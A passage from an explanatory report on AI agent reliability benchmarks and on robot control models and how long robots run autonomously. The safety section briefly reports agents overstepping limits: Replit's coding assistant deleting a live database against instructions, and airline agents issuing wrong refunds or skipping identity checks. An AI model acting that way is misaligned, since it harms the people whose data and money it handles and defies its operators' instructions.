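The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions with short answers that an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds, and it passes if the final database matches the correct one. The team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions.

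Most models scored close to 1 on a test of robustness to faults, but the test was milder than its stated fault rate suggests. A program gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, the same program retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so an agent would see a fault in only about 2% of its calls.

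GPT-4o rephrased each task in five versions, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. One GAIA-style question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The team also renamed data fields and changed formats, so a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. Models handled the new formats well but differed widely in how they handled rephrasing. Performance dropped more on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question may search for the wrong thing from the start.

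Like the average success rate, the robustness scores can hide changes on individual tasks. If rephrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its score is still 1.

### How often the five runs disagree

GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.83 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With five runs per task, mixed results split either 4–1, which scores 0.36, or 3–2, which scores 0.04. A score of 0.83 therefore means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on between 18% and 27% of the tasks. On GAIA it scored 0.60, which means mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the tasks.

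Even so, GPT-5.5 is closer to agent A than to agent B on the airline tasks. It succeeded 79.5% of the time on average. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have scored only about 0.48 over five runs.

An agent can also score high on outcome consistency by failing the same tasks every time. In Princeton's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, the least accurate model succeeds 12.9% of the time but ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, with models that succeed 68–79% of the time. The team also found that its agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. A fault like that lowers accuracy but can raise outcome consistency.

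In their blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave the preprint's range for outcome consistency, 30–75%. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so those figures are in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. With the corrected formula, the range is 55–87%, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

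Over two years of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 models range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability.

Those ranges exaggerate the difference, because even the worst model starts at 0.69 and has little room to improve. A fairer measure is the share of each shortfall that a newer model removed. The table shows this share for pairs of models from the same company. The scores come from Princeton's GPT-5.5 page, its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for the Gemini models, its *Provider* page on Google. Unreliability here means 1 minus the overall reliability score.

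| Models and benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability | Fall in failures | Fall in unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 48% | about 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 37% | about 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 50% | about 20% |

By this measure, GPT-5.5's reliability on the airline tasks nearly kept pace with its accuracy. Reliability lags much more clearly on GAIA, where Princeton also found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, although the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

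Rabanser and colleagues expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Each step cuts the shortfall from perfect reliability by a factor of ten, which is another reason to compare shortfalls. A straight line through the team's early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but the team rejects that forecast.

### Predicting which attempts will fail

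An unreliable agent is easier to use if it can flag its failed attempts. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Newer models were generally better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but they were not always better at telling successes from failures.

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy of the 15 models, but its discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, was 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.5 did better on τ-bench, at 0.72. Its Brier score was 0.844, only slightly better than the 0.837 an agent would have scored by reporting 79.5% confidence after every task.

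That comparison shows that the overall score can rise with accuracy alone. An agent that always reports its true average success rate, $a$, has a Brier score of $1-a(1-a)$. This score rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.84 at 80%, even though the agent is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Some of the measured improvement in reliability is therefore improvement in accuracy, and reliability may lag further behind than the overall scores suggest.

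A confidence rating at the end of a run can flag a doubtful answer for a person to check, but it comes too late to stop a wrong refund or return-to-sender request.

### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because an average would hide the worst violations, which are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset. In one of the incidents that motivated their study, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

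Their safety score is 1 minus the rate at which an agent breaks rules times the severity of the violations. Severity counts as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with a low-severity violation in 4%, so users need to see both components. The severity scale is also too narrow for extreme cases, since deleting a company's only database can count at most four times as much as a low-severity violation.

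On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a rule about 6% of the time. The average severity was 0.6, which gave it a safety score of 0.96. These figures are rough because GPT-4o, a much older model, judged the violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across models.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that builds on the four dimensions, also warns that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that keep memories or act on the outside world.

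### Different routes to the same result

Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions from run to run but in a different order. When the result is the same, whether the order matters depends on which actions are swapped. In the parcel errand, an agent can look up the tracking number before or after it checks the user's calendar, but it should check that the parcel qualifies before it submits the request. The metric for order counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another, so it penalises both swaps alike.

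An agent whose trajectory varies between runs is harder to audit, and its work is harder to undo. Some runs can also break a rule yet reach the correct result, as when a customer service agent changes the right booking but skips the identity check. But an agent that knows several routes may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users drop the trajectory metrics.

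Dropping the two trajectory metrics reduces the lag but doesn't remove it. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, outcome consistency on GAIA rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while similarity in the order of actions fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Without them, the gain in overall reliability would be about 0.06 instead of 0.04.

### Other evidence on repeated success

As of 25 November 2026, Princeton had not scored any model newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results can't show whether later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have closed the gap. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one could change the scores.

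The data company Toloka found a similar pattern in models of the same generation. In its *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 ranked first of 18 models on routine office tasks and solved 52% of them in all five runs. By the most generous count, it solved only about 60%. If that count requires just one success in five runs, GPT-5.5 failed most of the remaining tasks every time, so running it again would seldom have helped.

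Agents can fail even more uniformly in coding. Auptim's *The Consistency Trap*, a second-hand account of a March 2026 paper, reports that when Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed to fix a software fault, it failed the same way in all five runs 71% of the time. A user who reruns such an agent and gets the same answer may wrongly conclude that the answer is correct.

On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 falls between agents A and B, because METR ran each task six times and saw mixed results on only about a third of them. GPT-5 solved another third in all six runs. If it kept solving those, it would succeed eight times in a row on at least a third of the tasks, compared with 0.4% if every task were a coin toss. But six runs are too few to show that it would keep solving them, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task still has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs.

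### What aviation and industrial control demand

Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. For industrial control, they cite SIL 4, the strictest level of an international safety standard, and give its limit for the probability of a dangerous failure as 1 in 100,000. The most accurate agent in their study failed one task in five.

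The numbers are not directly comparable, because one is a rate per hour and most failed agent tasks endanger nobody. But the gap is wide enough to matter for any agent that acts without review. In their blog post, the Princeton researchers estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that level.

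Current benchmarks are also far too small to show that an agent has reached such a level. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 26 airline tasks, run five times each, make 130 runs, so a perfect record would rule out failure rates above roughly 2.3%. Even that bound is optimistic, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent samples of an airline's work. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

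Aviation could not prove that it meets its own reliability target by testing alone, since that would take about three billion flight hours. Its standards also require flight-critical software to behave deterministically and engineers to specify the conditions it will operate in. General-purpose agents meet neither requirement, because their outputs vary, people can ask them for almost anything, and the websites and tools they use keep changing. It is also unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result in an unsafe way.

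Reliability is easier to test when the job is narrow. A developer could list most of the situations that arise on one parcel carrier's redelivery form, define what counts as a failure in each, and run thousands of tests on a copy of the site. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

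## How does a robot turn an instruction into movement?

Software agents act by writing text, which is what language models produce anyway. A robot arm needs numbers instead, often a target angle for every joint 50 times a second. At that rate, two minutes of clearing a table takes 6,000 sets of angles. A robot gets from the instruction to those numbers in several steps:

| Step | At the table |
|---|---|
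| Instruction | The user says "clear the table" |
| Scene understanding | The robot locates two bowls, a half-full glass, an empty bottle and a letter |
| Subtask | "Pick up the nearest bowl" |
| Movement command | Target angles for the arm's joints and an opening width for the gripper |
| Motor control | Enough force at each joint to reach its target |
| New observation | Fresh camera images and joint readings |

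The robot uses the new observation to interpret the scene again, and the cycle repeats. The steps run at very different rates. A subtask can last several seconds, while motor control may run a thousand times a second.

### Choosing from a list of skills

SayCan, a Google system from the 2022 paper *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a language model only to choose subtasks. Engineers gave the robot a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge, and each skill came with its own movement software. At every step, the system scored each skill $s$ by multiplying two probabilities:

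$$\text{score}(s) = P(s \text{ is a useful next step}) \times P(s \text{ succeeds from here})$$

The language model estimated how useful a skill would be for the instruction by rating how well the skill's description continued a written plan. A separate network, trained on robot experience, estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current situation.

Suppose the language model gives "put the bowl in the basket" a probability of 0.6 and "pick up the bowl" 0.3. The gripper is empty, so the first skill has a 0.05 chance of success and the second has 0.8. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives scores of 0.03 and 0.24, so the robot picks up the bowl. The system then adds that skill to the written plan and scores the whole list of skills again.

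The language model in this design received no camera data about the table, because only the second factor used it. The robot also couldn't perform any action outside its list, however sensible the plan.

### A model that puts out movements

In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a large model that generated robot actions directly. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares its importance for robotics to that of GPT-3 for language models. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works. Such a model starts as a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, and further training teaches it to produce movements. In the survey's notation, it is a policy

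$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t), \qquad A_t = (a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the positions of the robot's joints. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk of $H$ future movements.

These models can interpret a scene inside the network without producing a list of objects, so nobody can check whether the model has mistaken a letter for rubbish until the arm moves. Most of them also receive only the current images, which makes it hard to keep track of anything out of view. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, a model that also takes up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart.

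Developers disagree most about the form of the output. Early models expressed movements as tokens from the language model's vocabulary. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, describes each movement of an arm with seven numbers for position, orientation and gripper. Its developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to represent those bins (Hochedel and Lalonde, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). If the range is 10 centimetres, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide, which is precise enough for handling a bowl.

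Speed is a bigger problem. OpenVLA produces the seven tokens for each command one after another, so one second of movement at 50 commands a second takes 350 tokens. Kadam and Parsa report that it produces about six commands a second on a high-end graphics card, so it would need about eight seconds to compute one second of movement.

A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs the numbers directly and all at once, which makes it up to 26 times faster. Its training minimises the average error against the demonstrations. But if half the demonstrations reach around the left of a glass and half around the right, the movement with the smallest average error may run straight into the glass. The method therefore suits narrow tasks in which the demonstrations agree.

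Diffusion and flow matching avoid the compromise by generating one complete movement at random from the plausible ones. Flow matching begins with a chunk of random numbers, $A^0$, and turns it into a finished chunk, $A^1$, in $n$ steps:

$$A^{\tau + 1/n} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{n}\, v(A^{\tau};\, I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

The network $v$ has learned how to change random numbers into movements like those in the training data. One random start may lead to a path left of the glass and another to a path right of it, but few should lead to the middle. Diffusion reaches a similar result by learning to remove noise in stages. Ai and colleagues use five steps of flow matching to produce all 50 movements in a chunk.

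Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the default in leading systems, but tokens are still useful in training. In π0.7, the vision-language part learns to predict movement tokens, while a smaller network, the action expert, learns flow matching from the vision-language part's internal activity. The developers block the action expert's training signal from reaching the vision-language part, because an untrained action expert can damage what that part has already learned about images and language.

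### Demonstrations, video, simulation and failed attempts

Teleoperated demonstrations are the most direct training data. π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. LingBot-VLA, an open model from 2026, improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

The recordings also have to match the robot's cameras and controls. Hochedel and Lalonde trained OpenVLA further on recordings from their industrial arm. The model looked promising on recorded data but was unstable when it controlled the arm. They traced much of this difference to details such as coordinate conventions, image preparation and the timing between camera and arm. They also suspected that pauses in the demonstrations teach a model to freeze.

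Video of people doing chores is far more plentiful than robot data, but it doesn't include joint angles for a robot to copy. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 therefore describes actions as relative movements of a hand or gripper, which works for both people and robots. Its training included 20,000 hours of first-person video. The humanoid robot company Figure collects such video through a phone app, according to its *Introducing Index*.

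A robot can fail any number of times in simulation without breaking anything real. The first GR00T model used 780,000 simulated trajectories. Simulated contact never quite matches real contact, however, so developers vary the simulated conditions widely in the hope that real conditions fall within the range.

Recordings of a robot's own attempts show what happens after a mistake, which careful demonstrations rarely do. But a model that simply imitates these attempts also learns the mistakes. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

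They tested the labels on laundry folding by training eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their recordings, with and without labels. Adding data kept improving the models trained with labels, even though the data's average quality fell, but it could make the models trained without labels worse. Another method, RECAP, trains a network to estimate how much better or worse than expected each movement turned out, and the robot then learns to prefer the better ones. Kadam and Parsa report that RECAP more than doubled the work done per hour on the hardest of its tasks.

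In tests on the earlier model π0.5, general web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, while data from other robots and places mattered for work in unfamiliar homes. For example, web data could help the model recognise a letter even if the robot data didn't show a robot handling one.

### One second on old information

Suppose a model takes 200 milliseconds to produce each output and a robot arm needs 50 commands a second. With one command per output, the arm would get only five a second. The model therefore produces a chunk of 50 commands in each output, enough for one second.

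In that second, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres based on old images. The images were already 200 milliseconds old when the movement began, so the last command depends on a view of the table from almost 1.2 seconds earlier. If someone moves the bowl in the meantime, the gripper may close on air or hit the glass. Motor control can't prevent this, because it keeps the joints on targets that are now wrong.

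Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, examined the internals of π0.5 and found that it uses the same image features, with nearly the same weight, for every movement in a chunk. Those features guide the first movements well but become increasingly outdated for later ones.

### Running only part of a chunk

The robot can run the first part of a chunk, discard the rest and take a new image. That shortens the distance it travels on old information, but a robot that waits for each new chunk then spends more of its time standing still. For the model in the example:

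| Commands run per chunk | Distance travelled on one set of images | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 cm | 17% |
| 25 | 25 cm | 29% |
| 10 | 10 cm | 50% |

Short runs have another cost. Each new chunk may follow a different plan, so an arm that has started around the left of the glass may switch to the right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula. Let every switch between chunks cost $c$, and let a run of $e$ movements depart from the ideal path by $k\,e \log e$. A job of $L$ movements contains $L/e$ runs, so the total loss is

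$$L\left(\frac{c}{e} + k \log e\right)$$

This is smallest when $e = c/k$. The best run length is longer when the penalty for switching is larger, and shorter when drift is faster. The formula is meant only to show that a best length exists, not to calculate it for a real robot.

*PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with π0.5 on 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Running 5, 25 or 50 commands from each 50-command chunk gave average success rates of 48.8%, 57.8% and 53.4%. The best length depends heavily on the task. For stacking bowls, all three lengths gave success rates between 85% and 89%. On a task with bottles, the success rate was 0.3% with runs of 5 and 79.3% with runs of 25.

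PACE varies how much of each chunk of planned movement the robot carries out before taking a new image. Arms usually slow down just before a grasp or a release, so PACE runs each chunk only up to the first marked dip in planned speed. Average success in simulation rose to 64.2%. On real robots it was 70.4%, compared with 50.7% when they ran whole chunks. The default version needs demonstrations of each task to decide which dips count, but a single setting for all tasks still reached 62.4% in simulation.

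Training a model to predict commands that the robot will discard improves its performance. On six of the tasks, models that learned to predict 50 commands and ran 10 succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for models that learned to predict only those 10. Nie and colleagues think that learning to predict longer sequences teaches a model how a whole movement unfolds.

### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

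With asynchronous inference, the model computes the next chunk while the robot runs the current one. This removes the pauses, but the new chunk is out of date when it arrives. In the example, the arm has run ten more commands since the images were taken, and it would jerk if the new chunk followed a different plan.

Real-time chunking smooths the transition between chunks. The model treats the commands that will run while it computes as fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to continue from them. π0.7 learned to do this with simulated delays of up to 12 commands, or 240 milliseconds, which would cover the delay in the example.

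The drawback is that the model can no longer change a stretch of the movement, so a robot that moves smoothly can still react slowly. Suppose the robot takes new images every 25 commands and a glass tips over just after one set. The next images can be up to half a second away, and the model then needs another 200 milliseconds. The arm can travel 35 centimetres before its path changes. Even if the model runs without a break, the arm can travel up to 20 centimetres.

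### A slow planner and a fast controller

Developers can also divide the work between networks that run at different speeds. In the first GR00T model, the vision-language part runs 10 times a second and the robot receives 120 actions a second. The general form that Kadam and Parsa give comes down to two steps:

$$z_t = \text{planner}(\ell_t,\ I_{0:t}), \qquad A_t = \text{controller}(z_t,\ q_t,\ I_t)$$

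where $I_{0:t}$ stands for all the images so far and $z_t$ is the message from the slow planner to the fast controller, such as a written subtask, a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal.

Only the planner receives the instruction $\ell_t$. If the user says "clear the table, but be careful with the glass" and the planner passes on only "pick up the glass", the controller never receives the warning. When the subtask is written in words, a person can at least see what was left out. Some designs instead pass a list of numbers, which can carry more detail but which nobody can read. The planner's message can also go out of date. For example, if the user says "leave that one", the controller keeps reaching until the planner's next update.

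The division can make long delays tolerable. AsyncVLA, a navigation system, runs its large model on a remote computer. A small network on the robot adjusts the model's output to what the robot currently sees, which lets the system cope with communication delays of up to six seconds. A robot arm working among glasses would need a much more capable fast controller to tolerate such delays, because the controller would have to react to contact as well as steer around obstacles.

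### Three current systems

π0.7 combines all of these remedies. A planner with the same architecture as the main model writes the next subtask. A separate image generator may also draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later, because "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle. It draws a new picture when the subtask changes or after four seconds.

The main model receives the original instruction along with the subtask and the pictures, so a warning about the glass would still reach it. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which 860 million belong to the action expert. The robot runs 15 or 25 commands from each 50-command chunk. A simple controller then moves each joint with a force of the form

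$$F = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. The constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ set the strength of each.

π0.7's training data includes clearing tables, with rubbish going in the bin and dishes in a tub. To test whether the model follows instructions or repeats its training, Ai and colleagues told it to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. It did much better than earlier models, which struggled. A model that repeats its training may treat any paper as rubbish, including the letter.

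A person can also talk the robot through an unfamiliar job, such as loading an air fryer, one instruction at a time. After the team trained the planner on those spoken steps, the robot did about as well without coaching. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), other companies have been able to adapt the firm's newest models and run them on the firm's servers since October 2026. When a model runs there, each command depends on a network connection as well as the model's speed.

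Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, separates the planner more sharply from the model that controls movement. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, works out the steps, directs a vision-language-action model and tracks progress until the task is done (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It can also call tools such as Google Search and work with any lower-level movement model (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). It is therefore a language-model agent in the ordinary sense, with a robot among its tools. The system handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, although Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. A smaller movement model runs on the robot itself, for places without a reliable connection.

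A humanoid must also keep its balance, because lifting a bowl shifts its weight. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction and passes on a goal as a list of numbers. System 1 uses the cameras, fingertip sensors and joint positions to set targets for the whole body 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright.

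System 0 is much smaller, with 10 million parameters. It learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion by training in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full.

### Which parts are language models?

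| Part | What it does | Is it a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7's planner | Writes the next subtask | Yes, with vision |
| π0.7's image generator | Draws the goal | No |
| π0.7's main network | Processes images and instructions | It began as one |
| π0.7's action expert | Produces movements | No |
| π0.7's joint controller | Drives the motors | No, it is a short formula |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Plans, calls tools and tracks progress | Yes, with vision |
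| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Produces movements on the robot | It began as one |
| Helix 02, System 2 | Sets goals | It began as one |
| Helix 02, Systems 1 and 0 | Move and balance the body | No |

Gemini Robotics ER 2 builds on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) states that the on-device movement model builds on the company's smaller Gemma models. All three systems use language models mainly at the top level of control, where decisions are slow and general knowledge matters most.

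Figure built Helix 02 from an existing vision-language model, but Helix 2.5, released in September 2026, started with random parameters and learned first from recordings of human behaviour, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Figure then trained it on specific chores, such as tidying a living room and folding towels. This training may be enough for a robot that only has to move well. But deciding to leave an unopened letter on the table takes knowledge that such recordings may not contain, so the robot might still need a language model to supply it.

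## How long do robots work without human help, and why do they trail software agents?

How long a robot can work without help depends heavily on its job. In May 2026, three humanoid robots took turns sorting packages for more than 24 hours, according to the company that built them. In another test that year, robots had to drop objects into moving boxes, and the best one needed human help about every two minutes.

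Published success rates rarely show this difference. In a typical robot test, a person resets the objects after each attempt, whereas a robot at work has to start with the objects as its last attempt left them.

### Tasks per hour and time between interventions

*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper by the company Tommoro Robotics, proposes testing robots in continuous runs, typically an hour long. If a run lasts $T$ hours, the robot completes $N$ tasks and people step in $K$ times, then

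$$\text{tasks per hour} = \frac{N}{T}, \qquad \text{mean time between interventions} = \frac{T}{K}$$

An intervention is any moment when the robot can't continue without outside help. In Tommoro's tests, this happened when the robot ran out of time on a task or an operator stopped it.

Speed and success rate together determine how often people have to help. If a robot makes $a$ attempts an hour, each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and a person has to sort out every failure, the mean time between interventions in minutes is

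$$\frac{60}{a\,(1-s)}$$

A robot that makes 60 picks an hour and succeeds 99% of the time fails every 100 minutes on average, or about five times in an eight-hour shift. To fail only once a shift, it would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

| Success rate per pick | Time between failures | Failures per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 minutes | 48 |
| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 |
| 99.8% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 |
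| 99.9% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 every two shifts |

These are averages. With a 99.8% success rate, the robot would get through a whole shift without a failure only 38% of the time. It would need a 99.99% success rate to do so 95% of the time.

Robots can also work longer without human help by recovering from their own failures. If a robot succeeds 99% of the time and fixes four in five of its failures itself, a person has to step in only about once a shift.

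Tommoro's real-world test was far from these levels. A humanoid robot took objects from two crowded bins, one with each hand, and dropped them into a box passing on a conveyor belt. Each model controlled the robot for an hour.

| Model and training data | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, standard recordings | 19 | 46 seconds | 19.6% |
| GR00T N1.5, standard recordings | 33 | 54 seconds | 33.0% |
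| GR00T N1.5, play and continuous recordings | 63 | 78 seconds | 57.7% |
| π0.5, play and continuous recordings | 79 | 95 seconds | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137 seconds | 82.7% |

Habilis-β needed help about 26 times an hour, which would be about 210 times in an eight-hour shift. People also did work that the count leaves out, such as shuffling the objects in the bins after five interventions in a row.

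Standard training recordings begin with a tidy scene and end when the task succeeds, so a model never learns to handle the disorder that builds up over an hour. Tommoro added recordings of people moving objects around freely with the robot, and about ten hours of recordings in which they repeated the task without stopping. With the added data, π0.5 succeeded more than three times as often.

Tommoro's simulated tests show why tasks per hour and time between interventions should be reported together. Training on sped-up recordings raised Habilis-β's rate from 251 to 573 tasks an hour but cut the time between interventions from 72 to 39 seconds. The success rate hardly changed, so the robot failed more often per hour mainly because it attempted more tasks. A factory that pays for each finished task would prefer the faster version, while the slower one would suit a person looking after several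 robots at once.

The time between interventions also depends on how long people wait before stepping in. The three simulated tasks had time limits of 15, 15 and 30 seconds, so a robot that never completed anything would average 20 seconds between interventions. GR00T N1.5 with standard recordings succeeded 0.5% of the time and averaged 20.4 seconds. A time of 39 seconds is only about twice what a robot would average by always failing.

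### Runs that last a day or a shift

The longest runs in Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) come from a model that practised on the robot itself. It made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. It also folded 50 items of laundry in a home, both unfamiliar to it, and assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

The company reports a success rate of over 90% on these jobs. At 90%, one drink in ten would fail, so an 18-hour run is better evidence that the robot can continue after a failure than that it rarely fails.

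Physical Intelligence blames much of robots' unreliability on learning only from demonstrations. A robot that puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place faces a situation that isn't in its training data. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors compound. Software agents' errors also cluster, but the agents can often return to an earlier version of a file.

The company's remedy, RECAP, combines practice with coaching from an expert, who takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover. The robot also has to learn which earlier action caused a failure. For example, it may fail to insert the coffee holder into the espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP cut failure rates by half or more.

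Work for paying customers is a better test than a company's own trial. Physical Intelligence (2026) gives results from two robot makers that use its models. One of them, Ultra, ran a robot for a full shift packing real online orders at "96.4% autonomy". If that figure is the share of time in an eight-hour shift, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes.

Those 17 minutes could be about 100 ten-second corrections, with the robot needing help every five minutes, or three or four five-minute stoppages, with help needed only every two hours or so. The time between interventions determines how closely someone has to watch the robot, and it can't be worked out from the percentage of autonomous time alone.

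The other company, Weave, uses robots to fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in to get the folds right. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's early training halved interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%.

### When a language model steers the robot

Ultra's and Weave's robots use vision-language-action models. General language models started much further behind. *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test by the company Andon Labs, tested whether they could deliver butter in a household setting. The model could take photos, view a map with a grid, send the robot to a point on it and exchange messages with people on Slack. It also had to understand social cues and make sensible assumptions.

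The models did poorly. People who steered the same robot with the same controls and tools generally did better, so the hardware can't explain the difference.

Language models have since caught up with people on one skill that such an errand needs. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photos. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But an agent can draw a good plan and still get lost when it has to act on one, so this score doesn't show how well Gemini would do on the butter errand.

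Progress on a robot dog was faster still. In August 2025, Anthropic asked staff with no robotics expertise to program the dog for a series of tasks. Its best model at the time could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that ten months later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed everything the staff had managed, without help and about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. The paper stresses that language models are still far from solving robotics.

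GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the positions a gripper should move to instead of leaving them to another model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by the group Grid Robotics, collects the early results. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model from the previous generation with the same controls. On RobotWorld, a broader set, Astra reached only 19% and completed none of the 11 tasks that involved walking or similar movement.

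Many of these simulations pause while the model reasons. On 54 tasks with moving scenes, Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused and 17 when it kept running. One system's success rate on RoboDojo fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when testers enforced the benchmark's step limit, because nearly all its successes came after that limit. In a test with real robots, tasks took about 100 times as long as they take a person, mainly because of the model's reasoning time.

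Williams (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra has to pause for seconds before its next movement. It is also far too large to run on the robot itself, so a robot would still need a smaller local model in case its connection failed. Researchers disagree about whether such models will replace specialised ones. One told Williams that a single large model could do both the reasoning and the movement, while another thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes.

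The newest results come from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by Playground, a company that ranks robot models. On the hardest tasks in a test with real robots, the best language model fully completed one in ten. Including failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, or about 3 minutes and $11.50 per attempt.

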